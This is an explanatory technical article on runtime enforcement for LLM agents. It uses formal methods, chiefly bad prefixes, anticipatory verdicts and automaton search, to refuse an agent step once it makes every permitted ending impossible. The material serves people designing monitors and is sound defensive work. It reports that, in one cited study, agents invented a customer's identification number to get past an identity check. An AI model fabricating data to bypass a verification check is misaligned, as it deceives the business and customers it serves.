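# Blocking action prefixes that can only end in a policy violation

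## When can a sequence of agent actions no longer end within the policy?

Runtime enforcement means checking a program's actions while it runs and refusing those that would break a rule. Operating systems have done this for decades, for instance when they deny a program access to a file. A newer use is with AI agents, programs in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search, a payment or an e-mail. The model picks each call based on what earlier calls returned, so nobody can read the full sequence beforehand and approve it. But a company can place a second program, the enforcer, between the agent and its tools. The enforcer sees each proposed action before it runs and can refuse it.

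Refusing the action that breaks a rule sometimes comes too late, because an earlier, ordinary step has already removed every way to finish within the rules.

Consider a customer-support agent with three actions. It can open a complaint on a customer's behalf (o), read a confidential record (r), and send a message to someone outside the company (m). Its employer has laid down two rules:

- Rule 1: after reading a confidential record, the agent sends no outside message.
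- Rule 2: the agent answers every opened complaint with an outside message before the session ends. (One message answers all the complaints opened before it.)

If the agent opens a complaint and then reads a confidential record, it can no longer satisfy both rules, even though no rule forbids either step. If it then sends an outside message, it breaks rule 1, and if it never sends one, it breaks rule 2. The order o, m, r satisfies both rules because the agent answers the complaint before it reads the record.

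So the order of the actions matters, and a check that looks at one action at a time cannot detect the problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls policies "action-local" if they decide on the current call alone, without using the history. Rule 1 depends on the history. But recording the full history is not enough either. An enforcer that tests each rule against every past step will still allow r, because the agent has not yet sent a forbidden message. The enforcer will then correctly refuse m, and the session will end with an unanswered complaint.

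*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans an agent's tool calls in advance and also checks them as they come. The paper notes that blocking an unsafe call can leave the agent stranded, and that earlier actions may have put it in a state from which it cannot recover.

### Bad prefixes

A few terms make the problem exact. A trace is the sequence of actions and events in one agent session. A prefix is the part of a trace that has happened so far, including the step now proposed. A completion is a way the session could go on from a prefix until it ends, and stopping at once counts as one. A policy determines which complete traces are permitted, so for mathematical purposes it is simply a set P of traces. Write st for the prefix s followed by the completion t. Then:

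**s is a bad prefix if st ∉ P for every completion t.**

The prefix o, r is bad because any completion that contains m violates rule 1, and any completion without m violates rule 2. The prefix o on its own is not bad, because the completion m gives a permitted trace. Reading the record is therefore the step that makes a violation unavoidable. The prefix r, o is also bad, because the agent reads the record and then takes on a complaint that it may no longer answer.

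The term "bad prefix" comes from Kupferman and Vardi's *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2010), their version of a 2001 journal article on the automatic verification of systems. They point out that every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a session that reaches one can no longer end within the policy. They call a bad prefix minimal if no shorter beginning of it is bad. An enforcer needs this notion so that it can refuse the last step while the agent can still comply. The prefix o, r is minimal, and refusing r leaves the agent at o, where it can still reply to the customer.

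The idea behind the term is older. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave formal definitions of two kinds of property that computer scientists had until then described mostly by intuition. A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen, and a liveness property that some "good thing" eventually does. The definitions turn on what can still follow an unfinished execution:

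- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that brings it into P.

Rule 1 is a safety property because no later action can undo an m that follows an r. Its only bad prefixes are those in which the forbidden message has already been sent. Rule 2 is a liveness property because, as long as the session is running, one more m will satisfy it, however many complaints are open. It therefore has no bad prefixes on its own. Combining the rules creates a new bad prefix, o, r, which is not bad under either rule alone, because the open complaint requires an m and rule 1 forbids sending one after r.

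The best-known result in the 1985 paper is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes the smallest safety property that contains the *whole* policy. For a support session that is still running, this amounts to three prohibitions: no outside message after reading a confidential record, no reading a confidential record while a complaint is open, and no opening a complaint after reading a confidential record. The employer wrote down only the first. The other two follow from the combination of the rules, so an enforcer that checks each rule separately misses them. Sorting the rules into safety and liveness and enforcing only the safety rules would miss them too, because it would enforce only rule 1.

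A policy like this one is neither a pure safety property nor a pure liveness property. In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Kupferman and Gal Vardi (the earlier paper's Vardi is Moshe) study such mixed properties and call a property "counterable" if it has at least one bad prefix. Every safety property that rules anything out is counterable, and no liveness property is. Many mixed properties are also counterable, including the support agent's policy.

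*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which policies a mechanism can enforce if all it does is watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate the policy. Schneider specified such policies with security automata, which build on the automata that *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) used to distinguish safety from liveness properties. Schneider's opening example is essentially rule 1, which forbids a Send after a FileRead. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and a FileRead moves it from the first to the second. The enforcer stops the program when the automaton has no transition for the program's next step, and in the "file read" state it has no transition for a Send.

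By definition, these mechanisms have no information about future steps, and the program might halt at any moment. Schneider concluded that a mechanism must therefore reject any unfinished execution that does not itself satisfy the policy, even if some continuation would satisfy it. Such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. For the support agent, it would have to refuse o, because a session that halted right after o would break rule 2. The agent would then comply with both rules, but it could never open a complaint, so it would be of little use for support.

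An enforcer that tests for bad prefixes is more lenient. It allows o, because o, m is a permitted trace, and blocks r. Its guarantee is weaker, because it keeps a permitted ending available but does not make the agent reach it.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished session

A plain yes or no is a poor description of a session that is still going on. After o the agent has an unanswered complaint, which would be a violation if the session ended now, but nobody would call it a failure yet. Researchers in runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against formal specifications, therefore use four verdicts. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, define them as follows for a rule φ and a trace so far s:

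- permanently satisfied: s satisfies φ, and so does every extension of s;
- currently satisfied: s satisfies φ, but some extension violates it;
- currently violated: s violates φ, but some extension satisfies it;
- permanently violated: s violates φ, and so does every extension.

Exactly one of the four verdicts applies after every trace. A monitor that issues them is anticipatory, meaning its verdict depends on the possible completions as well as on the prefix. When φ is the whole policy, "permanently violated" means the same as "bad prefix".

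The usual notation for such rules is linear temporal logic on finite traces, in which G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". Rule 1 becomes G(r → ¬F m) and rule 2 becomes G(o → F m). Here is how the verdicts develop in the two orders of events:

| Session so far | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Both rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
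| o | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| o, r | currently satisfied | currently violated | **permanently violated** |
| o, r, m | permanently violated | currently satisfied | permanently violated |
| o, m | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| o, m, r | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |

The step r after o changes the verdict on the conjunction but nothing in the columns for the single rules. "Permanently satisfied" never appears, because the agent could always still read a record and send a message afterwards. It does occur with other rules, such as a ban on issuing a ticket before payment, which is permanently satisfied once the payment is made.

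Researchers on business processes noticed well before language-model agents existed that rules can become impossible to satisfy together while each can still be satisfied alone. Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models*, give an example from shipping. A vessel may be under way by engine or by sail but never both, and a vessel that moors must use its engine at some time, before or after. Once a ship has moored and then set sail, it can no longer satisfy both rules, although neither is permanently violated. Maggi and colleagues call such a group of rules a conflicting set if dropping any one of them removes the conflict. They treat membership in a conflicting set as a fifth verdict, so an operator can see which rules conflict.

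*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nearly the same structure as the support agent's. Someone pays for a registration, which creates a duty to collect a ticket later, then accepts the regulations and cancels. A cancelled registration and a ticket exclude each other, so the cancellation permanently violates the policy as a whole, even though the verdict on each individual rule does not change.

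Recent agent guards can miss the same conflicts. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against temporal rules called contracts and uses the same four verdicts. It runs one checker per contract and blocks a call only on a permanent violation. If the employer entered rules 1 and 2 as separate contracts, both would still count as active after o, r, so ContrAgent would allow the read. It would then block the message and record a failure when the session ended. Entering the two rules as one contract would avoid this. Checking the rules for contradictions in advance would probably not help, because they are consistent with each other and become impossible to satisfy together only after certain prefixes.

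Any verdict still open becomes final when the session ends. De Giacomo and colleagues count a trace as compliant if it is "currently satisfied" at that point and as a violation if it is "currently violated". Xiao and colleagues prove that their blocking mode and their after-the-fact evaluation agree on safety rules, provided the contract's assumptions about its environment hold. No such agreement is possible for obligations, because a session consisting only of o fails without ever containing a bad prefix.

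### Why prohibitions alone leave nothing to anticipate

If rule 2 is removed from the support agent's policy, reading the record after opening a complaint becomes harmless, because the agent can still end the session or do anything other than send an outside message. More generally, if a policy contains only prohibitions and the agent may stop at any time, a prefix that has not yet broken a rule is not bad. Stopping after it is a permitted completion, because the agent takes no further action and so cannot take a forbidden one.

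A policy P made up only of prohibitions is prefix-closed, meaning that whenever a sequence st is in P, so is its prefix s. If s is in P, it is not bad, because the empty completion leaves it in P, and if s is not in P, no extension of it is either. The bad prefixes are therefore exactly those that have already broken a rule, and the minimal ones end with the forbidden step. An anticipatory monitor refuses the same action at the same moment as an ordinary one. The verdict "currently violated" never occurs under such a policy, because it applies only to a prefix that is outside P but has an extension in P.

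A harmless-looking step can therefore make a violation certain only if something must still happen, or will happen whatever the agent does. The most direct case is an obligation in the policy. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. An agent that receives such an invoice and then spends the budget on something else has arguably done nothing forbidden, but if no more money can come in, it has made a violation certain.

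Whether a sequence can still end within the policy depends largely on how the rule is worded. Schneider discusses a policy for an online seller under which, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. The seller can satisfy this rule without delivering, by ceasing to operate. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property, and Schneider's mechanisms cannot enforce it. Some policy languages for agents do not allow rules of the stronger kind. Xiao and colleagues observe that policies in FORGE, a rule system for groups of agents, can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. If stopping is acceptable, an enforcer of such a policy does not need to look ahead.

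Often stopping is not acceptable, because someone wants the job done. I suspect — 

and it is only a guess — that this is the commonest source of dead ends in practice. Both sample rules that He and colleagues quote from an airline-booking test are prohibitions: do not cancel a reservation without first checking that the passenger has flown none of its flights, and do not refund an amount that does not derive from the reservation. An agent that stops breaks neither. It merely fails the customer. He and colleagues count a run as successful only if every rule held *and* the task reached its intended outcome, and under that definition the task itself works as an obligation.

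Deadlines can also make stopping insufficient to prevent a violation. Schneider considers the rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Formally, this is a safety property, with an overlong wait as the bad thing. But time keeps passing after an enforcer halts the program, so the wait still exceeds the limit. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting prevents the violation. Events that nobody can prevent have the same effect as the passage of time. Suppose the support agent has queued a message that the mail server will send in one minute, and that the agent cannot recall. If the agent reads a confidential record during that minute, a violation is unavoidable even if rule 1 is the only rule.

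"May always stop" means that stopping never violates the policy, but stopping may still do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database can do a good deal of damage, yet the formal verdict on the halted session is "satisfied" if no rule requires the agent to finish. An enforcer can only protect obligations that are written into the policy.

The argument also depends on sessions being finite. Much of the classical theory concerns systems that run forever, such as network controllers, so Kupferman and Vardi's definition of a bad prefix considers only infinite continuations. Under that definition, prohibitions alone can make a violation unavoidable before the agent has done anything forbidden. Suppose one rule forbids the support agent from sending a message after reading a record, and another forbids it from doing anything other than sending a message after reading one.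 The agent can comply with both rules by ending the session after it reads a record. If it has to act forever, a violation is unavoidable once it reads the record, because any next action breaks one of the rules.

Agent sessions end, so the finite view fits them better. De Giacomo and colleagues make the same choice for business processes, but note that the rest of a trace, though finite, has no known limit on its length, so a monitor has infinitely many completions to consider. It can still reach a verdict by searching a finite automaton. One can also translate between the two views. Alpern and Schneider represent an execution that terminates by repeating its final state forever, so stopping is treated as one of the infinite continuations.

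### Unavoidable, forced and likely violations

People who say that an agent "is heading for a violation" may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

They may mean that every completion breaks the policy, so the violation is unavoidable. The sequence is then a bad prefix, and for o, r this follows from the rules alone. The claim depends on which completions count as possible. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) counts only those that a model of the system allows. In its example, a rover inspects a nuclear store, and the model says that it turns back and aborts the mission after any elevated radiation reading. As soon as such a reading occurs, the monitor reports that the rover can no longer complete its mission, although the rover has not yet aborted and has done nothing wrong. The model makes this verdict possible earlier, since completing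 the mission would otherwise still look possible, but an inaccurate model can make the verdict wrong.

They may instead mean that other people or systems can make the session end outside the policy, whatever the agent does from here. Suppose that every outside message needs a supervisor's approval. After o, m is still a permitted completion, so the prefix is not bad. But the supervisor can withhold approval until the session closes, and the session then violates rule 2 through no fault of the agent.

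Or they may mean that a violation is likely. This depends on how the particular agent tends to behave, which the rules cannot establish. Suppose that in nine out of ten logged sessions, the agent reads the confidential record before it replies to the customer. After o, the estimated chance of a violation is then 90%, even though the agent can still finish without one. Alamdari and colleagues work with this kind of claim. Their system includes a predictor that estimates the risk of future violations and a component that can alter the agent's inputs or replace its outputs before a predicted violation occurs.

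An unavoidable violation has probability 1 however the agent tends to behave, and it requires no action from anyone else. The reverse does not hold. An agent that always makes the same mistake will violate the policy with probability 1 even if it could act differently at every step, and a supervisor who could block every reply may never block one.

Refusing the step that completes a bad prefix blocks no permitted session, because no permitted session starts with that prefix, provided that the policy is written correctly and the enforcer has considered every possible completion. Refusing o because a violation could be forced, or is likely, can block a permitted session. The supervisor might have approved the message, and in one session out of ten the agent would have answered the customer first.

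## What is gained by refusing a step before the forbidden one?

Suppose the company in the support example tries two enforcers. The late enforcer refuses only the forbidden step, an outside message (m) after the agent has read a confidential record (r). The early enforcer also refuses any step that completes a bad prefix, such as reading a record while a complaint (o) is open. An agent tries to open a complaint, read a record and write to the customer, in that order.

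Under the late enforcer, the agent reads the confidential record and then cannot answer the customer. The early enforcer refuses the read, so the agent can still write to the customer and then read the record. The enforcer can also include an instruction with the refusal, "answer the open complaint first", because it can work out from the rules that the read becomes permissible after the message.

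The surest gain is that the agent can still meet its obligations, though it has to act while it can, and sometimes it can do little of value. If the agent needs the record to work out what to tell the customer, it can only send an empty reply beforehand, such as "we are looking into it", which technically satisfies rule 2 but helps nobody. The policy is then at fault, and the early refusal at least reveals the problem before the agent has seen the data.

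Stopping earlier also leaves less to undo, though how much less depends on what the agent does between the step that makes the violation unavoidable and the forbidden step. In the example, this is a single read, which nobody can reverse because the text stays in the model's working context for the rest of the session. If the agent had also issued a refund and changed a delivery address before trying to send the message, staff might have to reverse both, whereas a few searches would leave nothing to clean up. The complaint remains open under either enforcer.

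### Workflows that nobody may finish

The closest precedent comes from office software. A workflow is a set of tasks with rules about their order, such as the steps for paying an invoice. An authorization policy determines which employees may do which tasks. Many companies add separation of duty, which forbids one person from doing both of two sensitive tasks, so that nobody can commit fraud alone. These rules are prohibitions, and the obligation is to finish the work.

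A job can reach a dead end where nobody may do the next task. As dos Santos and Ranise (2017) describe in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, an administrator can then either give someone an extra permission, which breaks the intended policy, or cancel the job, which leaves the work undone. They consider it ideal if no job ever reaches that point.

The problem can arise with only two employees, as in this invoice example adapted from the abstract tasks in *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011). Ann may prepare an invoice for payment, approve it or send it back to the supplier. Ben may only prepare invoices. After someone prepares an invoice, the next task is either to approve it or to send it back, and whoever prepared it must not approve it.

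Ann has permission to prepare the invoice. But if she does, nobody can approve it, because separation of duty bars her from approving an invoice she prepared, and Ben lacks permission to approve it. An enforcer that checks only the current task lets Ann prepare the invoice, then has to refuse every approval. A better enforcer stops Ann from preparing it, even though she has permission, and leaves that task to Ben so that Ann can approve the invoice.

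Basin and colleagues call the dead end an obstruction. A workflow is obstructed when its process model allows some task next, but no user can do it without violating the policy. This is broader than a bad prefix. After Ann has prepared the invoice, she may still send it back, so the job can end within the policy. The workflow is still obstructed because the designers meant approval to be possible too. An obstruction-free enforcer must allow nothing that the policy forbids and ensure that, at every point, somebody can do each task the process model allows next.

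The choice between the two notions matters for an agent. A support agent that can close every complaint with an apology may never reach a bad prefix, even if it can no longer offer a refund. If the company cares about refunds, it has to specify them as either an obligation or an option that must stay open.

Obstructions can also take several steps to develop. The extended version of *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2012) describes a bank's procedure for valuing the collateral behind a loan. Alice does the first task, Claire the second, and Dave the third and fourth. Only Alice and Dave have permission for the fifth, but the policy excludes both because of who did the earlier tasks, so the job cannot finish without a violation.

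To prevent such cases, the software has to look ahead each time someone takes on a task. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) describes a way to do this. The workflow satisfiability problem is to find an assignment of people to all the tasks that respects every permission and constraint, or to determine that none exists. While a job is running, the system treats each task that already has a person as if only that person were authorized for it, adds the proposed choice, and solves the problem again. If no assignment exists, the choices made so far and the proposed one form a bad prefix, and the system refuses the proposed choice.

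The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. It includes graph colouring, a classic hard problem. If each step is a dot, each person is a colour, and a line joins any two steps that different people must do, then assigning people means colouring the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. The problem is often manageable in practice because, for several common kinds of constraint, the running time grows steeply only with the number of steps, and Crampton and colleagues note that workflows tend to have few steps compared with the number of users.

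Deciding whether an obstruction-free enforcer exists is also NP-hard. The exact method that Basin and colleagues describe takes time doubly exponential in the number of users and constraints, so they also offer faster approximations. These sometimes report that no enforcer exists when one does, but never report that one exists when none does. The fastest checks whether the maximum number of separation rules that apply to any one task is smaller than the minimum number of people authorized for any one task. If it is, an enforcer exists.

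The Ann and Ben example fails this test. Preparing and approving are each subject to one separation rule, and only one person may approve, so the number of rules on approving equals the number of people who may do it. An enforcer still exists, which reserves preparation for Ben, and the slower approximation finds it. On the collateral example, an implementation of the slower method took about 200 milliseconds, half of it network communication, so computing time is not much of an objection to looking ahead at that scale. Looking ahead is harder in an agent session because an agent usually makes up its plan as it goes, while a workflow system has a list of the remaining tasks.

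### Enforcers that step in too early

Research on runtime enforcement contains a warning against acting early. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) describe two enforcers for the rule that a server must answer one request before taking the next. One suppresses every request, so two requests can never occur in a row. The other lets a request through and suppresses further ones until the server has answered.

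Both enforcers prevent the violation, but they treat correct behaviour differently. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, runs essentially the same pair on the correct sequence request, answer, request. The enforcer that suppresses everything removes both requests, and the other changes nothing. Cassar calls the first approach premature and the second late, and prefers the second.

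The preference rests on two criteria. An enforcer is *sound* if every system running under it satisfies the rule, and *transparent* if it leaves the behaviour of any system that already satisfies the rule unchanged. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since an enforcer can often achieve it by suppressing everything. Transparency does not limit how an enforcer treats a system that sometimes violates the rule, so *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) adds a further requirement, "eventual transparency", for such systems.

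Whether the warning applies to the support agent's early enforcer depends on how early that enforcer acts. The server's rule is a pure prohibition, so the second request is both the forbidden step and the step that completes a bad prefix. An enforcer loses nothing by waiting for it. In the support example these are different steps, so an enforcer can intervene at three points. The table covers the case where every enforcer also blocks m after r and an agent whose action is refused moves on to the next one it had planned.

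| Where the enforcer steps in | Agent tries o, m, r | Agent tries o, r, m |
|---|---|---|
| refuses every o | m, r: permitted, but no complaint opened | r: permitted, but no complaint opened |
| refuses r while a complaint is open | o, m, r: unchanged | o, m: permitted |
| refuses only m after r | o, m, r: unchanged | o, r: **violates rule 2** |

Refusing every o, like suppressing every request, spoils sessions that would have been correct. Refusing r while a complaint is open spoils no correct session, and an agent that always complies never triggers this refusal. So transparency is no reason to wait for m, but it is a good reason not to intervene before r.

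Neither enforcer that allows o is sound for the whole policy, because an agent can always open a complaint and then stop. Of the two, only the late enforcer can itself cause the violation, by refusing the one action that would have answered the customer.

If an enforcer only forecasts violations, its operator has to weigh the correct sessions it stops against the violations it prevents.

### When blocking the forbidden step is enough

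Refusing early gains nothing when the enforcer can reliably block the forbidden step, the steps before it do no harm, and it is acceptable for the session to end there. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket when doing so is against the rules. The agent looks up the booking and tries to cancel it, the enforcer blocks the cancellation, and the agent tells the customer that it can't be done. This is the right outcome, and refusing the lookup would only have made the service worse.

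Simple gates at the moment of action can help a good deal in such cases. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark where an agent serves a simulated customer and is scored on the final state of the database. The agent is given a document of airline rules to follow, but its tools do not enforce them. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even if the rules forbid it. With a small model, GPT-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

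Each gate is a short piece of ordinary code. Before a call that would change the database, it reads the proposed call and the current records, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It changes nothing itself and makes no language-model calls. Reddy and colleagues used four gates:

- one blocks cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flight status rules out;
- one blocks baggage changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the rules;
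- one blocks any change to the number of passengers;
- one blocks changes to a record that the agent has not yet read in the session.

Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 fresh attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved more, with the estimated chance that all five attempts at a task succeed rising from 8% to 26%. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated.

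Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where at least one gate rejected a call, as expected if the gates caused it. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

A plain gate can raise the success rate because the blocked call would have ruined the result. In many of these tasks, the correct outcome is presumably that the agent leaves the reservation unchanged, so a refusal at the last moment is enough. The clearest example is a task in which the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The gate checks the booking instead of relying on the customer's account. The agents in this comparison succeeded in 16 out of 16 attempts with the gate and in at most one without it.

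The gates varied widely in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the rejected call. By that measure, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its rejections and the baggage gate in only 2 of 42. So a badly written check of the current action can over-block even without looking ahead. Gates also did not help in the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Successes there fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 attempts, a difference that may be chance but owes much to a coding mistake in a gate.

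### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal helps only if the agent then does something sensible. On one airline task, GPT-4o-mini kept making calls that a gate rejected instead of looking for a plan that complied, and it failed all five attempts.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found such failures on a larger scale in *The Verifier Tax*. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In their safety setup, the same model plans, proposes actions and checks each one against the rules. If an action fails the check, the model gets a critique and may try again, up to three attempts per turn. The checker intervened in up to 94% of sessions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Among sessions with at least one intervention, the success rate ranged from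 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks to nearly zero on complex retail tasks.

These numbers do not show what is lost by stopping too late. In the most common violation, the agent invented a customer's identification number to get past an identity check. An agent in that position can usually still comply with the policy by asking the customer for the number, so an enforcer that tests for bad prefixes would have had no reason to step in sooner.

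Enforcement was also weak in this setup, because after the third failed attempt the system carried out the last proposal anyway so that the session could continue. The sessions with interventions may simply have been harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, ranks the gap between blocked actions and safely completed tasks as the most important finding on enforcement, but gives the evidence for it the lowest of four certainty ratings because it comes from a single study on one benchmark.

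Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents recover so badly because they have probably seen few histories in training that contain a refusal. An agent is therefore more likely to make a mistake after one, and each mistake leads to a still less familiar situation. According to a standard result on imitation learning, errors that compound in this way can grow with the square of the number of steps rather than in proportion to it. Dantas and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and no study in their survey tests it. If it is right, it applies to early refusals as much as to late ones.

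An early enforcer is better able to tell the agent how to continue, because a permitted way to do so still exists. Some evidence suggests that this kind of help matters. Dantas and colleagues report that Agent-C, a system that generates a compliant tool call instead of just blocking a forbidden one, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. The gates of Reddy and colleagues also return a reason, but nobody has yet compared them with gates that refuse without one, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the explanation.

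The saving in computation is harder to establish. An early refusal avoids the calls an agent would have made between reaching the dead end and giving up, which could be a single call or a long series of retries. Sah and colleagues measured 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with enforcement as without. But their setup calls the model at least three times per turn, while the plain agent calls it once, which probably explains much of the increase. An early enforcer would add a similar number of tokens if it consulted a language model before every step, but not if it worked from fixed rules.

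None of these experiments compares an early enforcer with a late one on the same tasks, so the case for refusing the earlier step in language-model agents rests mainly on logic and on the workflow precedent. The case is strongest when an obligation is involved, and weak when the agent can tell the customer no.

Few existing systems refuse a step before the forbidden one. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitors for agents offer "only one-step or short-horizon guarantees". Some monitors consider the order of past actions, and one, ProbGuard, estimates the risk of a later violation. According to the survey, guarantees are limited because a monitor checking one action cannot reason about the safety of actions that the agent has not yet generated. Although this makes the agent's actions hard to predict, a monitor can still recognise a bad prefix, because it needs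 to know only which continuations the policy would permit.

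## How does a monitor find the first step that rules out every permitted ending?

A monitor cannot try every completion of a prefix, because a session can continue in infinitely many ways. It does not need to, because most of the history does not affect which completions the policy permits. For the support agent, only three things matter: whether a complaint is open, whether the agent has read a confidential record, and whether it has sent an outside message since reading one. An agent that has answered forty complaints and read no records has the same permitted completions as one that has just started.

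One exact method works out all such situations before the session and stores them as the states of an automaton. Another keeps the policy as a formula and, after every step, rewrites it into what the rest of the session must still satisfy. Both reach the same verdicts, but the first does most of its computation before the session and the second does it during the session, which largely determines which is practical for a given policy.

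### Searching an automaton backwards

An automaton for a policy has a finite number of states and, for each state and action, an arrow to the next state. The policy permits a trace if the trace ends in an accepting state. The support agent's policy needs five states:

| State | Situation | o leads to | r leads to | m leads to | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | start: no open complaint, no record read | O | R | S | yes |
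| O | complaint open | O | D | S | no |
| R | record read | D | R | V | yes |
| D | complaint open and record read | D | D | V | no |
| V | agent has sent a message after reading a record | V | V | V | no |

A state is dead if no sequence of actions leads from it to an accepting state. A program can find the dead states by starting from the accepting states and following the arrows backwards:

1. Mark the accepting states, S and R, as live.
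2. Mark every state that has an arrow into a live state. This adds O, because m leads from O to S.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing. Here the next round already adds nothing, because every arrow out of D or V leads to D or V.
4. The states still unmarked, D and V, are dead.

Let F be the set of accepting states, and let δ(q, a) be the state that action a leads to from state q. The search starts with L₀ = F and computes Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ ∪ {q : δ(q, a) ∈ Lᵢ for some action a} until the set stops growing.

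During the session, the enforcer tracks the current state. When the agent proposes an action, the enforcer looks up the state that the action's arrow leads to and refuses the action if that state is dead. After a refusal, the current state stays the same. In the example, the enforcer refuses r in state O, o in state R and m in state R. These are the three prohibitions that follow from the two rules together.

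The method is exact because each prefix leads to one state, and that state determines all the permitted completions. A prefix is therefore bad if and only if it leads to a dead state, so the enforcer refuses the first step that completes a bad prefix and never blocks a step that leaves a permitted ending possible. The rules never leave the agent stuck, because every live state either is accepting, so the agent may stop, or has an arrow to another live state. If the search also records the arrow through which it first reached each state, the enforcer can tell the agent the shortest way to finish, which from O is m.

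Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined three verdicts for unfinished executions in *Monitoring of real-time properties*: "true" if every continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2007), they showed how to build the smallest possible deterministic monitor, which reaches each verdict as early as possible. "Inconclusive" covers both "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", but an enforcer only needs to recognise "false" to decide whether to refuse a step.

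The smallest automaton for the support agent has four states instead of five, because neither D nor V permits any completion and the two can be merged. Merging states that permit the same completions therefore also finds the dead ones. But it hides whether an agent has already broken a rule or can just no longer avoid breaking one, which someone reading the log may want to know.

The backward search processes each arrow once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the automaton. During the session, each proposed action takes one lookup, however long the session has been running. But the automaton can be very large. If the company distinguishes 20 kinds of complaint, each of which needs its own kind of reply, the automaton needs a separate state for every combination of open complaints, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, states.

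In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This can happen when a rule compares distant parts of a session. Suppose the agent may end by quoting a ticket number, spelled out as n binary digits, only if the same number came up earlier. There are 2ⁿ possible numbers, and the automaton has to distinguish every set of numbers that may have come up, so it needs at least 2 to the power of 2ⁿ states. When n is 10, this minimum is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 decimal digits, although the formula is fairly short.

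### Rewriting the rules after every step

The rewriting method, progression, avoids building the automaton. It splits each part of a formula into a claim about the current step and a claim about the rest of the session. "Always x" becomes "x now, and always x from the next step on". "Eventually x" becomes "x now, or eventually x from the next step on". Once the agent has acted, the monitor evaluates the claims about the current step as true or false and removes them from the formula.

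Write P for the support agent's two rules together. The remaining requirements then develop as follows:

| Session so far | What the rest must satisfy | Can any continuation satisfy it? | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | P | yes | S |
| o | P, and eventually m | yes, for example m | O |
| o, m | P | yes | S |
| r | P, and never m | yes | R |
| o, r | P, and eventually m, and never m | **no** | D |
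| o, r, m | false | no | V |

The third column shows the look-ahead check. After each rewriting, the monitor passes the remaining formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any trace makes the formula true. If none does, the prefix is bad. In this example, the solver reports a contradiction as soon as the agent proposes r after o, so this method blocks the same step as the automaton.

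Winkler and colleagues give a procedure for doing this for all four verdicts and prove it correct. At every step, the monitor rewrites the formula twice, once as if the session ended there and once as if it continued. An "eventually m" that has not yet been satisfied becomes false in the first version and stays in the second. If the session would comply by ending now, the solver checks whether some continuation could still violate the policy. If it would not comply, the solver checks whether some continuation could still satisfy the policy, and the verdict is "permanently violated" if none can. An enforcer needs only the second check, or neither if the policy consists entirely of prohibitions.

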